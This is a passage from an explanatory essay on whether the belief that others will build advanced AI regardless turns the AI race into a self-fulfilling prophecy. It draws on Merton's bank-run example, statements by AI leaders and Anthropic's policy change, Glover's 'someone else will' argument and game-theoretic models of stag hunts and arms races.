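# Inevitability beliefs as self-fulfilling prophecies in AI competition

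## What does it mean for a belief in inevitability to make itself true?

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that is false or undecided when people form it and becomes true because they act on it. Sociologists and economists have used the idea to explain bank panics, investment bubbles and the effect of teachers' expectations on their students. In the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the belief is that others will build it regardless. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in an essay that Quartz covered in January 2026.

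If enough people in the field believe a race is inevitable and act on that belief, they may cause a race in which each side goes faster, or takes less care, than it would if it expected the others to hold back. The belief may instead be a correct reading of the situation, because the money and military power at stake would push everyone to race whatever anyone expected. The two cases look much the same to the people involved.

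### Merton's bank

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with an invented bank run. In 1932, a rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the sight of the queue frightens others into doing the same. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails within two days. The rumour was false when it began, but the withdrawals it caused made it true. Anyone who spread it can now cite the collapse as proof that they were right from the start.

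Each person in that queue may be acting sensibly. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) gives a simple model of why, illustrated here with made-up numbers. A bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 20 in cash and has lent out another 100, of which the borrowers would eventually repay 90. If the depositors wait, the bank will have 110 and can repay them all. If withdrawals exceed the cash, a receiver takes over and sells the loans in a hurry for 72, a fifth less than the borrowers would have repaid. In a run, then, the early depositors take the 20 in cash and the rest, who are owed 80, share the 72. A depositor who expects the others to wait therefore does best to wait too, since having an account is slightly convenient, but one who expects a run does best to withdraw early.

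Economists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no one can gain by changing only their own choice. This bank has two equilibria. In one, all the depositors wait, and in the other, they all rush to withdraw. Which one happens depends on what the depositors expect of each other, not on the loans.

A rumour can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived only if its borrowers would pay back at least 80 but less than 100. If they would pay back less than 80, the bank cannot repay everyone even when its depositors are calm. If they would pay back 100 or more, even the hurried sale covers every deposit, so nobody has a reason to run. (With deposits D, cash C, loans L and a share ρ lost in the sale, the return on each unit lent has to lie between (D − C)/L and (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L).) Much of the disagreement about AI is, in effect, about whether the competition lies in a middle range like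 this one or well outside it.

Merton's story depends on three conditions, and so does any claim that expectations created a race:

- The outcome was not already settled when people formed the belief.
- The belief changed what they did.
- What they did produced the outcome.

People who give a belief as their reason for acting may have had a different reason, so the middle condition should not be taken for granted. Biggs (2011) raises this objection in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* against Merton's main application, racial discrimination. Merton held that white Americans thought Black Americans less intelligent and therefore denied them a decent education, which made them do worse academically. Biggs suspects that the belief was more an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little. An executive who wanted to move fast anyway could use "our rivals will build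 it" as the same kind of excuse.

Biggs adds a requirement that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on. Merton's depositors do, since they think the bank failed because it was unsound. British drivers know that they keep to the left only because everyone else does, so Biggs doesn't count driving on the left as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Two AI companies that each admitted to racing only because the other was racing would also fail his test. The stricter definition isn't needed to decide whether expectations can cause a race. It matters more for the remedy, since explaining the mechanism may help people who have misunderstood it but will do little for people who already see it and feel stuck.

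Predictions can also defeat themselves. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. For example, a water company warns that the reservoir will be dry by August, so households stop watering their lawns and the reservoir doesn't run dry. The effect of a forecast depends a lot on what people think they can do about it. Someone who sees a coming AI race as a danger may press for an agreement to avoid it, while someone who sees it as a settled fact will hurry. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the dangers of a race between the United States and China, plainly hoping to prevent one. If such a warning works, it will look mistaken afterwards because the race won't have happened.

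### How often real banks fail this way

Merton's example of a sound bank ruined by a run is uncommon in practice. Correia, Luck and Verner used language models to search old American newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points. But most banks that suffered a run survived, and their survival depended mostly on their financial health beforehand. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did.

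The closest match to Merton's story is a set of 53 bank runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion rather than to trouble at the bank or in the economy. Only about six of the banks (11%) failed, and those turned out to be weak or fraudulent. *Failing Banks* (2026), by the same three economists, followed most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and found that simple figures from public accounts predict failures well, including those that involved runs.

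None of this refutes the theory, which applies only when the outcome is undecided. Many of these banks were probably too strong or too weak for a run to decide whether they failed. But a good model of how a belief could fulfil itself is poor evidence that one did, because a run on a bank that was already going to fail looks much like a run that causes the failure.

Sound banks survived because people acted to save them. Some owners publicly put in more of their own money. Other banks lent cash, or the local clearinghouse (an association of banks) inspected the books. Some banks closed for a while and then reopened. Several of these moves worked partly by changing what depositors expected, and Merton thought that deposit insurance had done the same on a national scale. By his figures, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the crash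 of 1929, against 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits. (Congress passed other banking laws at the same time, so the whole drop can't be credited to insurance.) Merton had little faith in simply telling people that their fears were groundless, whereas insurance removed their reason to rush to withdraw their money.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who call AI inevitable usually conflate three claims. The first, arrival, is that someone will eventually build advanced AI. The second, unresponsive rivals, is that competitors will go as fast as they can whatever we do. The third, futility, is that our restraint would therefore change nothing that matters.

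Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose two companies, A and B, would each need six years to build an advanced system carefully, or three if they skipped most of the safety testing. Each prefers the careful pace as long as the other keeps to it, but will skip the testing if it thinks the other is doing so. The claim of arrival is true, because the system comes in either three years or six. The claim of unresponsive rivals is false, because B will slow down if it can see that A has. The claim of futility is also false, because A's restraint leads to three more years before the system arrives and a system that has been tested.

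Even if B would race regardless, what A does could still make a difference. B might be copying A's results, in which case B would slow down if A did. Or the danger might grow with the number of untested systems, in which case A would reduce it by adding one fewer.

The claims also differ in whether believing them can make them true. Merton pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Likewise, predicting that a given design for an AI system will work does not make it work. (Biggs counts the placebo response as self-fulfilling, but there the belief acts on the believer's own body, and an engineer's confidence has no such direct effect on a chip.) In a competition, a belief can fulfil itself only to the extent that it is about what people will choose to do. The claim of arrival is partly about such choices. Belief cannot change whether advanced AI is technically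 possible, but somebody also has to pay for it, and people pay more readily for things they expect to happen.

The claim that rivals are unresponsive is odder. Suppose A believes that B will race whatever A does, so A speeds up, and B then speeds up because A has. A will naturally feel vindicated, since B did race. But B might have held back if A had, so A's belief that B would race regardless remains untested, and testing it would have required A to wait. A mistaken belief of this kind can therefore last a long time, in what Merton called a "reign of error."

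### Whose expectations matter

At least four groups make choices that depend on what they expect the others to do. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide how fast to build and how much to test. Governments decide what to fund and what to regulate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the American government's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies "win this race". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Investors decide how much computing power developers can afford, and *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls some of their spending on data centres "faith-based". Researchers decide where to work, and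 one who thinks the technology is coming anyway has less reason to turn down a job building it.

In Merton's story of a bank run, each withdrawal gave the next depositor a reason to worry. Governments and AI companies also watch each other, and a new data centre or a rival's latest model can give them a similar reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but that it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold.

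One explanation Biggs offers for why people act on such a belief before checking it is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. A depositor who withdraws needlessly loses an afternoon, but one who wrongly stays put may lose everything, so even a small chance that the rumour is true justifies withdrawing. This fits AI fairly well, since a government that fears permanent defeat by a rival may reason the same way. The comparison is weak in one respect, because racing needlessly is a minor mistake only if racing is safe, and Rendall and colleagues argue that it could end with humanity losing control of its machines.

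Biggs's other explanation is that someone gains from spreading the belief. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares essays by the leaders of two competing AI firms, published within weeks of each other, and finds that both present AGI as the next stage of human history. Rivals in a young industry might have good reason to promote the same belief, even if they hold it sincerely, because a shared expectation of success can help every firm.

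### What would count as evidence

Everyone would be racing whether expectations caused the race or the payoffs forced it, so the fact that everyone is racing supports neither explanation over the other. A counterfactual would separate them, and Biggs recommends asking it directly: would the outcome have been different if people had believed something else, with everything else unchanged? Game theorists can build the answer into a model, either as a stag hunt, where racing is the better choice only if the other side races, or as a prisoner's dilemma, where it is better regardless, but finding out which model fits takes evidence about actual people.

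If officials talked about a rival's sprint before it began, the timing fits the self-fulfilling account. This is weak evidence on its own, because an accurate forecast would also come before the sprint. Records of what the rival was planning at the time are much better evidence, and historians often have them for older arms races.

Better still are cases where one side changed its behaviour and the other side had a chance to respond. Merton had one of these. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of ordinary jobs, many Black workers took the ones that employers offered during strikes, which seemed to prove the point. In industries where the unions let them in, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. A comparable finding for AI would be a developer or a country that visibly held back and rivals that eased off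 in response. If the rivals saw the restraint, believed it and kept going at full speed, that would count heavily the other way. (If they never believed it, the case says very little.)

Experimenters can also change beliefs while keeping the payoffs fixed. In a study that Biggs describes, a music website showed its users false download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. This led people to download many more of the bad songs, but over time the very best songs climbed back up the list because of their quality.

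The strongest evidence against the self-fulfilling account would resemble the banks' financial data in *Failing Banks*. If profits and military value were enough to predict who races and how hard, expectations would explain little. The account would also be weaker if organisations that never believed in a race moved just as fast, or if organisations decided to speed up first and only later started talking about rivals.

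A belief may also have a real but small effect. Researchers told teachers at the start of a school year that certain students had unusual promise, though they had chosen those students at random. About 63% of them later scored above the median of the other students, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In ordinary classrooms, teachers' expectations are mostly accurate to begin with. The belief that others will build AI regardless could likewise be largely right about a competition that would have happened anyway, while still adding to its speed.

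## Who has said that AI will be built regardless, and what has it been used to justify?

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. Altman argued that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of nonprofit. Musk thought it was probably worth a conversation, and that December they launched OpenAI. The emails became public years later when Musk sued Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints them.

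People have since used Altman's premise to justify founding or joining AI companies and developing AI faster, to raise money, to argue against pauses and regulation, and to feel better about work they had already done. These uses depend on different claims, so evidence against one claim may not count against the others.

### Starting a company and paying for it

Altman's case for OpenAI assumes that AI will be built regardless and that his group would handle it better than Google. It doesn't need the further claim that staying out is futile. That claim is hard to reconcile with his case, because if it matters who builds AI first, staying out makes a difference.

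In the email, Altman also treats Google's speed as fixed. If a new lab made Google hurry, everyone would have less time for safety work, but he didn't take this into account. He soon had some reason to do so. On the day OpenAI launched, he told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the next day OpenAI gave its founding staff an extra $100,000 each. If Altman had heard correctly, DeepMind began reacting to OpenAI before the public knew it existed, though bidding for researchers isn't the same as building AI faster.

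Musk mostly brought up rivals as a reason to spend. In November 2015 he wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. The following February he wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and three days later he told Greg Brockman, another founder, to offer recruits more money or "get whipped by Deepmind". Fortune (2024) quotes another email in which he called Tesla the only path that could "hold a candle to Google". OpenAI's leaders said he had been trying to make OpenAI part of Tesla, so he was now using Google's lead to argue for control as well as money.

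Musk's rule of overestimating competitors makes sense for a single company, much as withdrawing money early makes sense for a depositor who fears a bank run. But if two rivals follow it, each prepares for a stronger opponent than it has, and each one's preparations make the other's overestimate look reasonable.

A company raising money has to convince investors that the technology is coming and that a slow company will miss out on the profits. It doesn't need to claim that its rivals would keep going at the same pace if it slowed down. That hardly matters to investors, since nobody is asking them to fund a slowdown.

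### Refusing to slow down

Anyone who rejects a pause on the grounds that AI will be built regardless also has to claim that rivals would keep going, because something that is coming anyway can still come slowly.

In May 2025, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked JD Vance, the American vice-president, whether the government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well, which could leave Americans under the power of Chinese AI. He raised this as a question and didn't claim that China would carry on, though a listener could easily think he had.

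Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that the idea of stopping AI or even substantially slowing it is "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. If one company doesn't build it, he wrote, others will do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop when the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

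The argument about authoritarian countries does most of the work. Amodei thought that industry standards and regulation could manage the race between companies inside the democracies, which means that those companies are not unresponsive after all. He didn't treat the authoritarian countries' pace as fixed either. Denying them chips might slow them for a few years, and the democracies could spend that time building more carefully. So he rejected the strongest form of the futility claim, and he used the rest of his argument to call for export controls and some regulation. Other people use much the same premise to oppose regulation. (Amodei changed his own position on slowing down in September 2026.)

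In the essay, Amodei also calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". But he attributes rivals' pace to money and military power, and doesn't consider whether expectations might be adding to it.

A month later Anthropic acted on similar reasoning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic promised in early versions to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. It had always kept the right to revise the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes that promise. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole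 industry should do, and Anthropic won't commit to doing the latter alone.

Anthropic's main reason was that a lone pause could backfire. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

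The policy is worded more carefully than Kaplan's remark. In it, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic thus gave up the promise on the basis of a forecast about its rivals. That could be the start of a self-fulfilling prophecy, or it could be sensible planning based on a correct forecast.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change besides its rivals. In its announcement, it said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to put the strictest protections in place. It might have rewritten the policy even if it had trusted its competitors completely.

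The announcement itself contains some evidence against the claim that rivals are unresponsive. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, although publishing a framework is far easier than pausing, so this doesn't show that they would have joined a pause. Anthropic also kept some conditional commitments in an appendix. It will delay a model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risks are contained. It will also delay a model if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that all of them have catastrophic risk under control. This second commitment would be pointless if Anthropic were sure its rivals would never take care. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix.

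### "If I don't, someone else will"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. By calling it an excuse, he suggested that he didn't find it very convincing. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. It would be better if nobody did this work.
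2. If I refuse, someone else will do it about as well and about as soon.
3. So my refusal won't prevent the harm.
4. If refusing won't prevent the harm, doing the work isn't wrong.
5. I may as well do it, then, especially if I need the money or would be more careful than my replacement.

This is the claim of futility applied to one person. Someone may rely on it to justify taking a job or to ease their conscience afterwards, but they can still change course only in the first case.

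In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that refusing to do something is pointless if someone else will do it anyway. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. Glover found the argument hard to dismiss because he agreed that consequences are what count. But he also saw that it would excuse even working as a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do it.

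He replies that step 3 covers only one of the consequences. Even if the weapons get made either way, a scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, whereas the person who takes the job in their place might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job for clever reasons may get into the habit of deceiving people. These considerations often outweigh the reasons for taking the job, but Glover admitted that they won't always. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good than harm by accepting.

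Some people would refuse even then. Glover calls their reasoning the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's idea that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admired people who live this way but thought the principle mistaken, because others may suffer when someone refuses in order to avoid doing wrong themselves.

Some side effects are what Glover calls spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others go on to do it. These matter especially in a race. When people rush to sell a currency, each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales, much as withdrawals did at Merton's bank. A refusal that seems to change nothing can slow a spiral or start one in the other direction. But Glover says that people seldom know where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. An AI researcher who resigns, for example, can't tell how many colleagues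 will follow, if any.

Glover also addresses the related excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry, and a bandit who took a whole plate would clearly have wronged someone. Glover concludes that when harm builds up gradually, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total. But when harm depends on a sharp threshold, as in an election, an extra contribution may do nothing.

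Both patterns occur in AI. If all that matters is whether anyone builds the technology, one more developer may make no difference once another is certain to succeed. But if each developer adds a little to the haste, its contribution matters even when nobody can identify it separately.

The argument also fits an employee much better than a founder. In Glover's example there is one job, and the laboratory is equally well staffed whoever takes it. OpenAI's founders gave Google a new competitor rather than filling a vacancy it had left. The argument fits even employees imperfectly, since AI labs plainly don't regard their best researchers as replaceable. In the 2016 emails, Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote that "powerful ideas are produced by top people", and Brockman worried about how much Google would pay to keep one of them.

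### When everyone says it about everyone else

A common response to "someone else will" is to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover didn't think this helped. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who had argued that the question has to include all the relevant facts. The question then becomes roughly what would happen if every qualified scientist accepted the job when someone equally qualified would take it if they refused. The answer is that nothing would change, so the question gives the scientist no new reason to refuse.

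The argument that someone else will build AI anyway works as long as that "someone else" is not one of the people asking whether to build it. Suppose instead that there are only three AI companies, A, B and C, and that each would hold back if it felt sure that the other two would. A builds because it expects B and C to build, and B and C reason the same way. Each company predicts the others correctly, but the explanation for why all three are building is circular, because each company's decision depends on the others'. Each can cite the other two as its reason, but the three together can't use the argument because there is no fourth company.

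If a fourth company, D, would build AI regardless of what the others did, the argument is no longer circular, because the other three can all point to D. This may be why people who make the argument so often point to someone they can't easily bargain with. Altman pointed to Google, Vance to China and Amodei to authoritarian governments.

The argument is then only as strong as the evidence about D, including how fast D is. If D is two years behind, D can't explain why A, B and C hurry during those two years, except to the extent that they need the time to stay ahead. Amodei's "nearly as fast" leaves such a gap, and a few months could matter if the developers spent them on testing.

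Recognizing that each company is building AI because the others are doesn't make it safe for any one of them to stop. Glover pointed out that a country in a balance of terror might disarm because it would be good if everyone did, and be destroyed because nobody else had. But because the companies' reasons depend on one another, each company's justification can be accurate even though the group as a whole has none.

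The excuse is also easy to abuse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on Glover's essay, describes a worry he discusses at the end, that if most people accepted this way of thinking, they would use it to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. Part of Glover's answer was that people can also learn about spirals and will correct themselves when they see one starting. That seems optimistic for an industry in which the people best placed to notice a spiral also make money from it.

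### Do the speakers believe it?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks the rhetoric serves the people who use it. It argues that talk of AGI gives the subject "a veneer of inevitability", since if one company doesn't build it, another will. The institute says this keeps investors paying for the data and computing power that a handful of firms already control, and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". It recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on AI, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field, and failed to meet the programme's own goals.

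That episode shows that fear of a rival can attract funding for a machine that is never built, though it doesn't show that today's companies are wrong about their rivals. The institute's point about who profits has held up better than its doubts about whether AGI was close. Quartz made the same point about Amodei more rudely, saying he had given his warning from "a podium built out of venture capital".

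Emilio Barkett offers a less accusatory explanation in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a close reading of Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, both from autumn 2024. He finds that both men reject the role of prophet but still make lengthy prophecies, and that they admit to risks without letting them change their conclusions. They also make their companies seem necessary while hardly mentioning that they are companies. Above all, they present AGI as a destination. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and then describes a "path to the Intelligence Age", which suggests that the destination exists before anyone decides to go there. He sums up the technical history as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose to fund it.

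The evidence from Amodei's essay is weaker, because the passage Barkett relies on most is about democracy and the rule of law. In it, Amodei says that humanity was already heading towards them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get us there sooner. By January 2026 he was explicitly calling AI itself probably inevitable. Barkett acknowledges that he studied only two essays and no other companies, and that he didn't look at whether readers were persuaded. He doesn't accuse either man of bad faith, and suspects that running a company like theirs pushes people towards this kind of language whatever they privately think.

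The best reply to the cynics is that several of these people called AI inevitable when doing so did little for their image. Altman wrote his email in private, months before he had an AI company to promote. In it he also promised to support all regulation "aggressively", so at that point he wasn't using inevitability to keep the government away. When he and Musk drafted the opening of OpenAI's public announcement that December, they wrote about benefiting humanity and spreading the technology widely, and left out both Google and the idea that nobody could stop AI. If inevitability had been mainly a sales pitch, they would probably have included it there. Hinton's remark didn't help his image either, since he was admitting to an excuse.

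It is harder to find a loss in Amodei's case. He writes that many people warned him that Anthropic could be treated unfavourably for supporting regulation and export controls, but that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. Dropping the promise to pause may have hurt Anthropic's reputation for caution, but it also removed a rule that might have cost the company a lot of money.

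Private documents are also imperfect evidence. Altman's email was private, but he was still trying to win Musk's support, and he knew that Musk worried about Google. The emails that became public are also only a selection. Many came out through a lawsuit, and OpenAI published some of its own choosing while it was fighting Musk in court. At best, they show that Altman believed AI would be built regardless, or at least thought the claim would persuade Musk, before he had a company to defend. They can't show that the belief was true, or that he would have stayed out of AI if he had thought someone could stop it. He may have sincerely held the belief and also badly wanted to be the one who built AI, and emails are unlikely to show how much each influenced him.

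## How can expectations alone tip a group into a race?

Companies that build AI only because they expect each other to build it are in much the same position as the depositors at Merton's bank. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to calculate how much each company has to trust the others before holding back makes sense.

### Two developers

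In a simple example, two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are made up and represent how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Each developer does better by doing what it expects the other to do. If the other restrains, restraining gets it 4 rather than 3, and if the other races, racing gets it 2 rather than 0. So there are two equilibria, both restraining and both racing, and both developers prefer the first. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can run off after a passing hare.

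Suppose a developer thinks the other will show restraint with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Restraint is better only if 4p > p + 2, which means p must be above 2/3. A developer that puts p at 60% should therefore race, even though it thinks its rival will probably show restraint and it would much prefer that both did. If both developers put p at 60%, both race, and each concludes that it had trusted the other too much.

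Call the payoff R when both restrain, P when both race, T for racing alone and S for restraining alone. The probability needed is then

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A developer loses P − S, here 2, by restraining when the other races, and R − T, here 1, by racing when the other restrains. The more a developer would lose by restraining alone, the more it needs to trust the other before restraining. If a developer that fell behind could partly catch up, raising S from 0 to 1, the threshold would drop from 2/3 to 1/2 even if neither developer became more trustworthy.

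Now raise the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 5 and leave everything else alone. Racing earns 5 instead of 4 if the other restrains, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which beliefs no longer matter. Even a developer that was certain of its rival's restraint would race. Both end up with 2, exactly as they do in the bad equilibrium of the stag hunt. (Which of the two games fits AI better is a question about the real payoffs.)

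That conclusion assumes that the developers choose only once. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) points out that a simplified version of a repeated dilemma can itself be a stag hunt. Suppose each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another, and each developer either always races or restrains until the other races and then races from then on. The expected total payoff is 10 each if both start with restraint and 5 each if both always race. If they differ, the one that always races gets 8 and the other gets 3. The threshold is now 1/2, so each developer's best choice again depends on what it expects the other to do. This works only if each developer can see what the other did and has time to respond, so it is little help if the first developer to pull ahead wins for good.

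Expecting a rival to race doesn't always make racing more attractive. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that it does so in their bargaining model only when conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to back down. Believing that the rival will race would then lead to caution, so the belief couldn't cause a race the way it does in a stag hunt.

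### More than two developers

Suppose there are now five developers, and restraint is the better choice for each only if all the others restrain. A developer that restrains still gets 4 if the other four do too, and 0 if any of them races. A developer that races gets 3 if the other four restrain and 2 otherwise. To choose restraint, a developer still needs to think there is at least a 2/3 chance that all of its rivals will restrain. If each rival restrains with probability q, independently of the rest, then q⁴ has to be at least 2/3, so q has to be at least about 90%.

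If a developer thinks each of its four rivals is 80% likely to show restraint, it should see only a 41% chance that all four will. With ten rivals, it would need to think each one was 96% likely to show restraint to see about a two-thirds chance that all ten will. Trust can therefore be high between every pair of companies and still be too low for the whole group to hold back.

Two assumptions make this look worse than it may be. The first is that rivals decide independently, but a treaty or a frightening accident could move all of them at once, and then the doubts wouldn't multiply in the same way. The second is that one racer spoils everything for the others, which may not be true, especially if that racer is far behind.

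### Which equilibrium to expect

The arithmetic gives the level of trust that restraint requires, but it doesn't predict how much trust people will have. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed comparing equilibria by what they called risk dominance. For two players, this means multiplying together what each would lose by departing from an equilibrium unilaterally. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the two-developer example, each developer would lose 1 by leaving joint restraint and 2 by leaving the joint race. The products are 1 and 4, so the race is risk-dominant. When the players are in identical positions, as they are here, an easier test is to assume that the other player is equally likely to restrain or race, and see which choice has the higher average payoff. Restraining would be worth 2 on average and racing 2.5.

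Harsanyi and Selten put more weight on whether everyone preferred one of the equilibria than on risk dominance, so they would have picked restraint here. Many game theorists would agree, reasoning that rational people can all see which outcome is better. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson doubt this and describe a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

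In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) also gave a deeper reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. They considered two players, each with two choices, who see the payoffs with small private errors. They proved that as the errors shrink towards zero, rational players must choose the risk-dominant action, which for the developers is racing.

The proof supposes that racing also earns a bonus, the same for both developers. This could be a government contract or, if negative, a fine. A bonus of zero gives the original game. If the bonus is above 1, racing is best whatever the other developer does, and if it is below −2, restraint is. In between, the best choice depends on what the other does. Each developer has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the bonus.

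1. A developer whose estimate is above 1 races.
2. Suppose that developer A's estimate is 0.99. Its rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is nearly an even chance that the rival's is above 1 and that the rival will race. At a bonus of 0.99, A would need to be more than 99% sure of the rival's restraint. So A races.
3. The rival can work this out. It therefore races at 0.99 too, and by the same reasoning at 0.98, and so on down.
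4. This continues for as long as an even chance of the other's restraint isn't enough to justify restraint. The trust required is (2 + bonus)/3, which falls to one half when the bonus is −0.5.

The same argument, starting from the large fines and working upwards, shows that both restrain when the bonus is below −0.5. Zero is above −0.5, so both race when the bonus is zero.

This is odd because the estimates may be very accurate. A developer that sees a bonus of about zero can be certain that nobody has a contract large enough to make racing the best choice whatever its rival does, and that its rival knows this too. But this isn't common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Somewhere along that chain is a developer that would race whatever its rival does, and in the proof this is enough to start the unravelling.

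Restraint is harder to sustain with more developers. Van Damme and Carlsson showed that in a stag hunt, a player right at the cut-off should consider every possible number of other players joining in equally likely. With five developers, that number can be anything from zero to four, so the chance that all four others restrain is only 1/5. Restraint would then require a fine on racing of more than 1.4, compared with 0.5 for two developers.

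The result is a theorem, but it depends on what the players know and how they learned it. Morris and Yildiz, in *Crises*, trace it to each player being completely unsure whether its own estimate is higher or lower than the other's. Yildiz's lecture notes, *Global Games*, show that if public information is also fairly precise, the cut-off can fall almost anywhere, depending on what that information is. A well-known forecast could then tip the players either way.

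The outcome also depends on whether the players have doubts about the same thing. Cooperation can survive in Van Damme and Carlsson's second version of the stag hunt, where each hunter has a small, separate chance of meeting an especially tempting hare. In the five-developer example, if each rival has a separate 1% chance of receiving an offer that would make it race, the chance that all four hold back is still 96%, which is enough for cooperation. Researchers have not agreed on a general rule for picking the equilibrium, and Silva (2024) proposes another in *Coordination in stag hunt games*.

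### How fear can spread from a few committed racers

A race can also start when each side's doubts about the other are independent, but only if those doubts are large enough. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modelled two governments deciding whether to buy new weapons. Each government would almost certainly prefer that neither side arm, but would rather arm than be the only one without the new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming (in money, votes or the leader's conscience) but not the other's, and the two costs are unrelated.

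Some made-up numbers show how fear spreads. Being unarmed against an armed rival costs a government 10. Being the only one armed is worth 0.2. The cost of the weapons is anywhere from 0 to 8, with every value equally likely. A government whose cost is below 0.2 arms whatever it expects, and only one government in 40 is like this. Another government might reason as follows:

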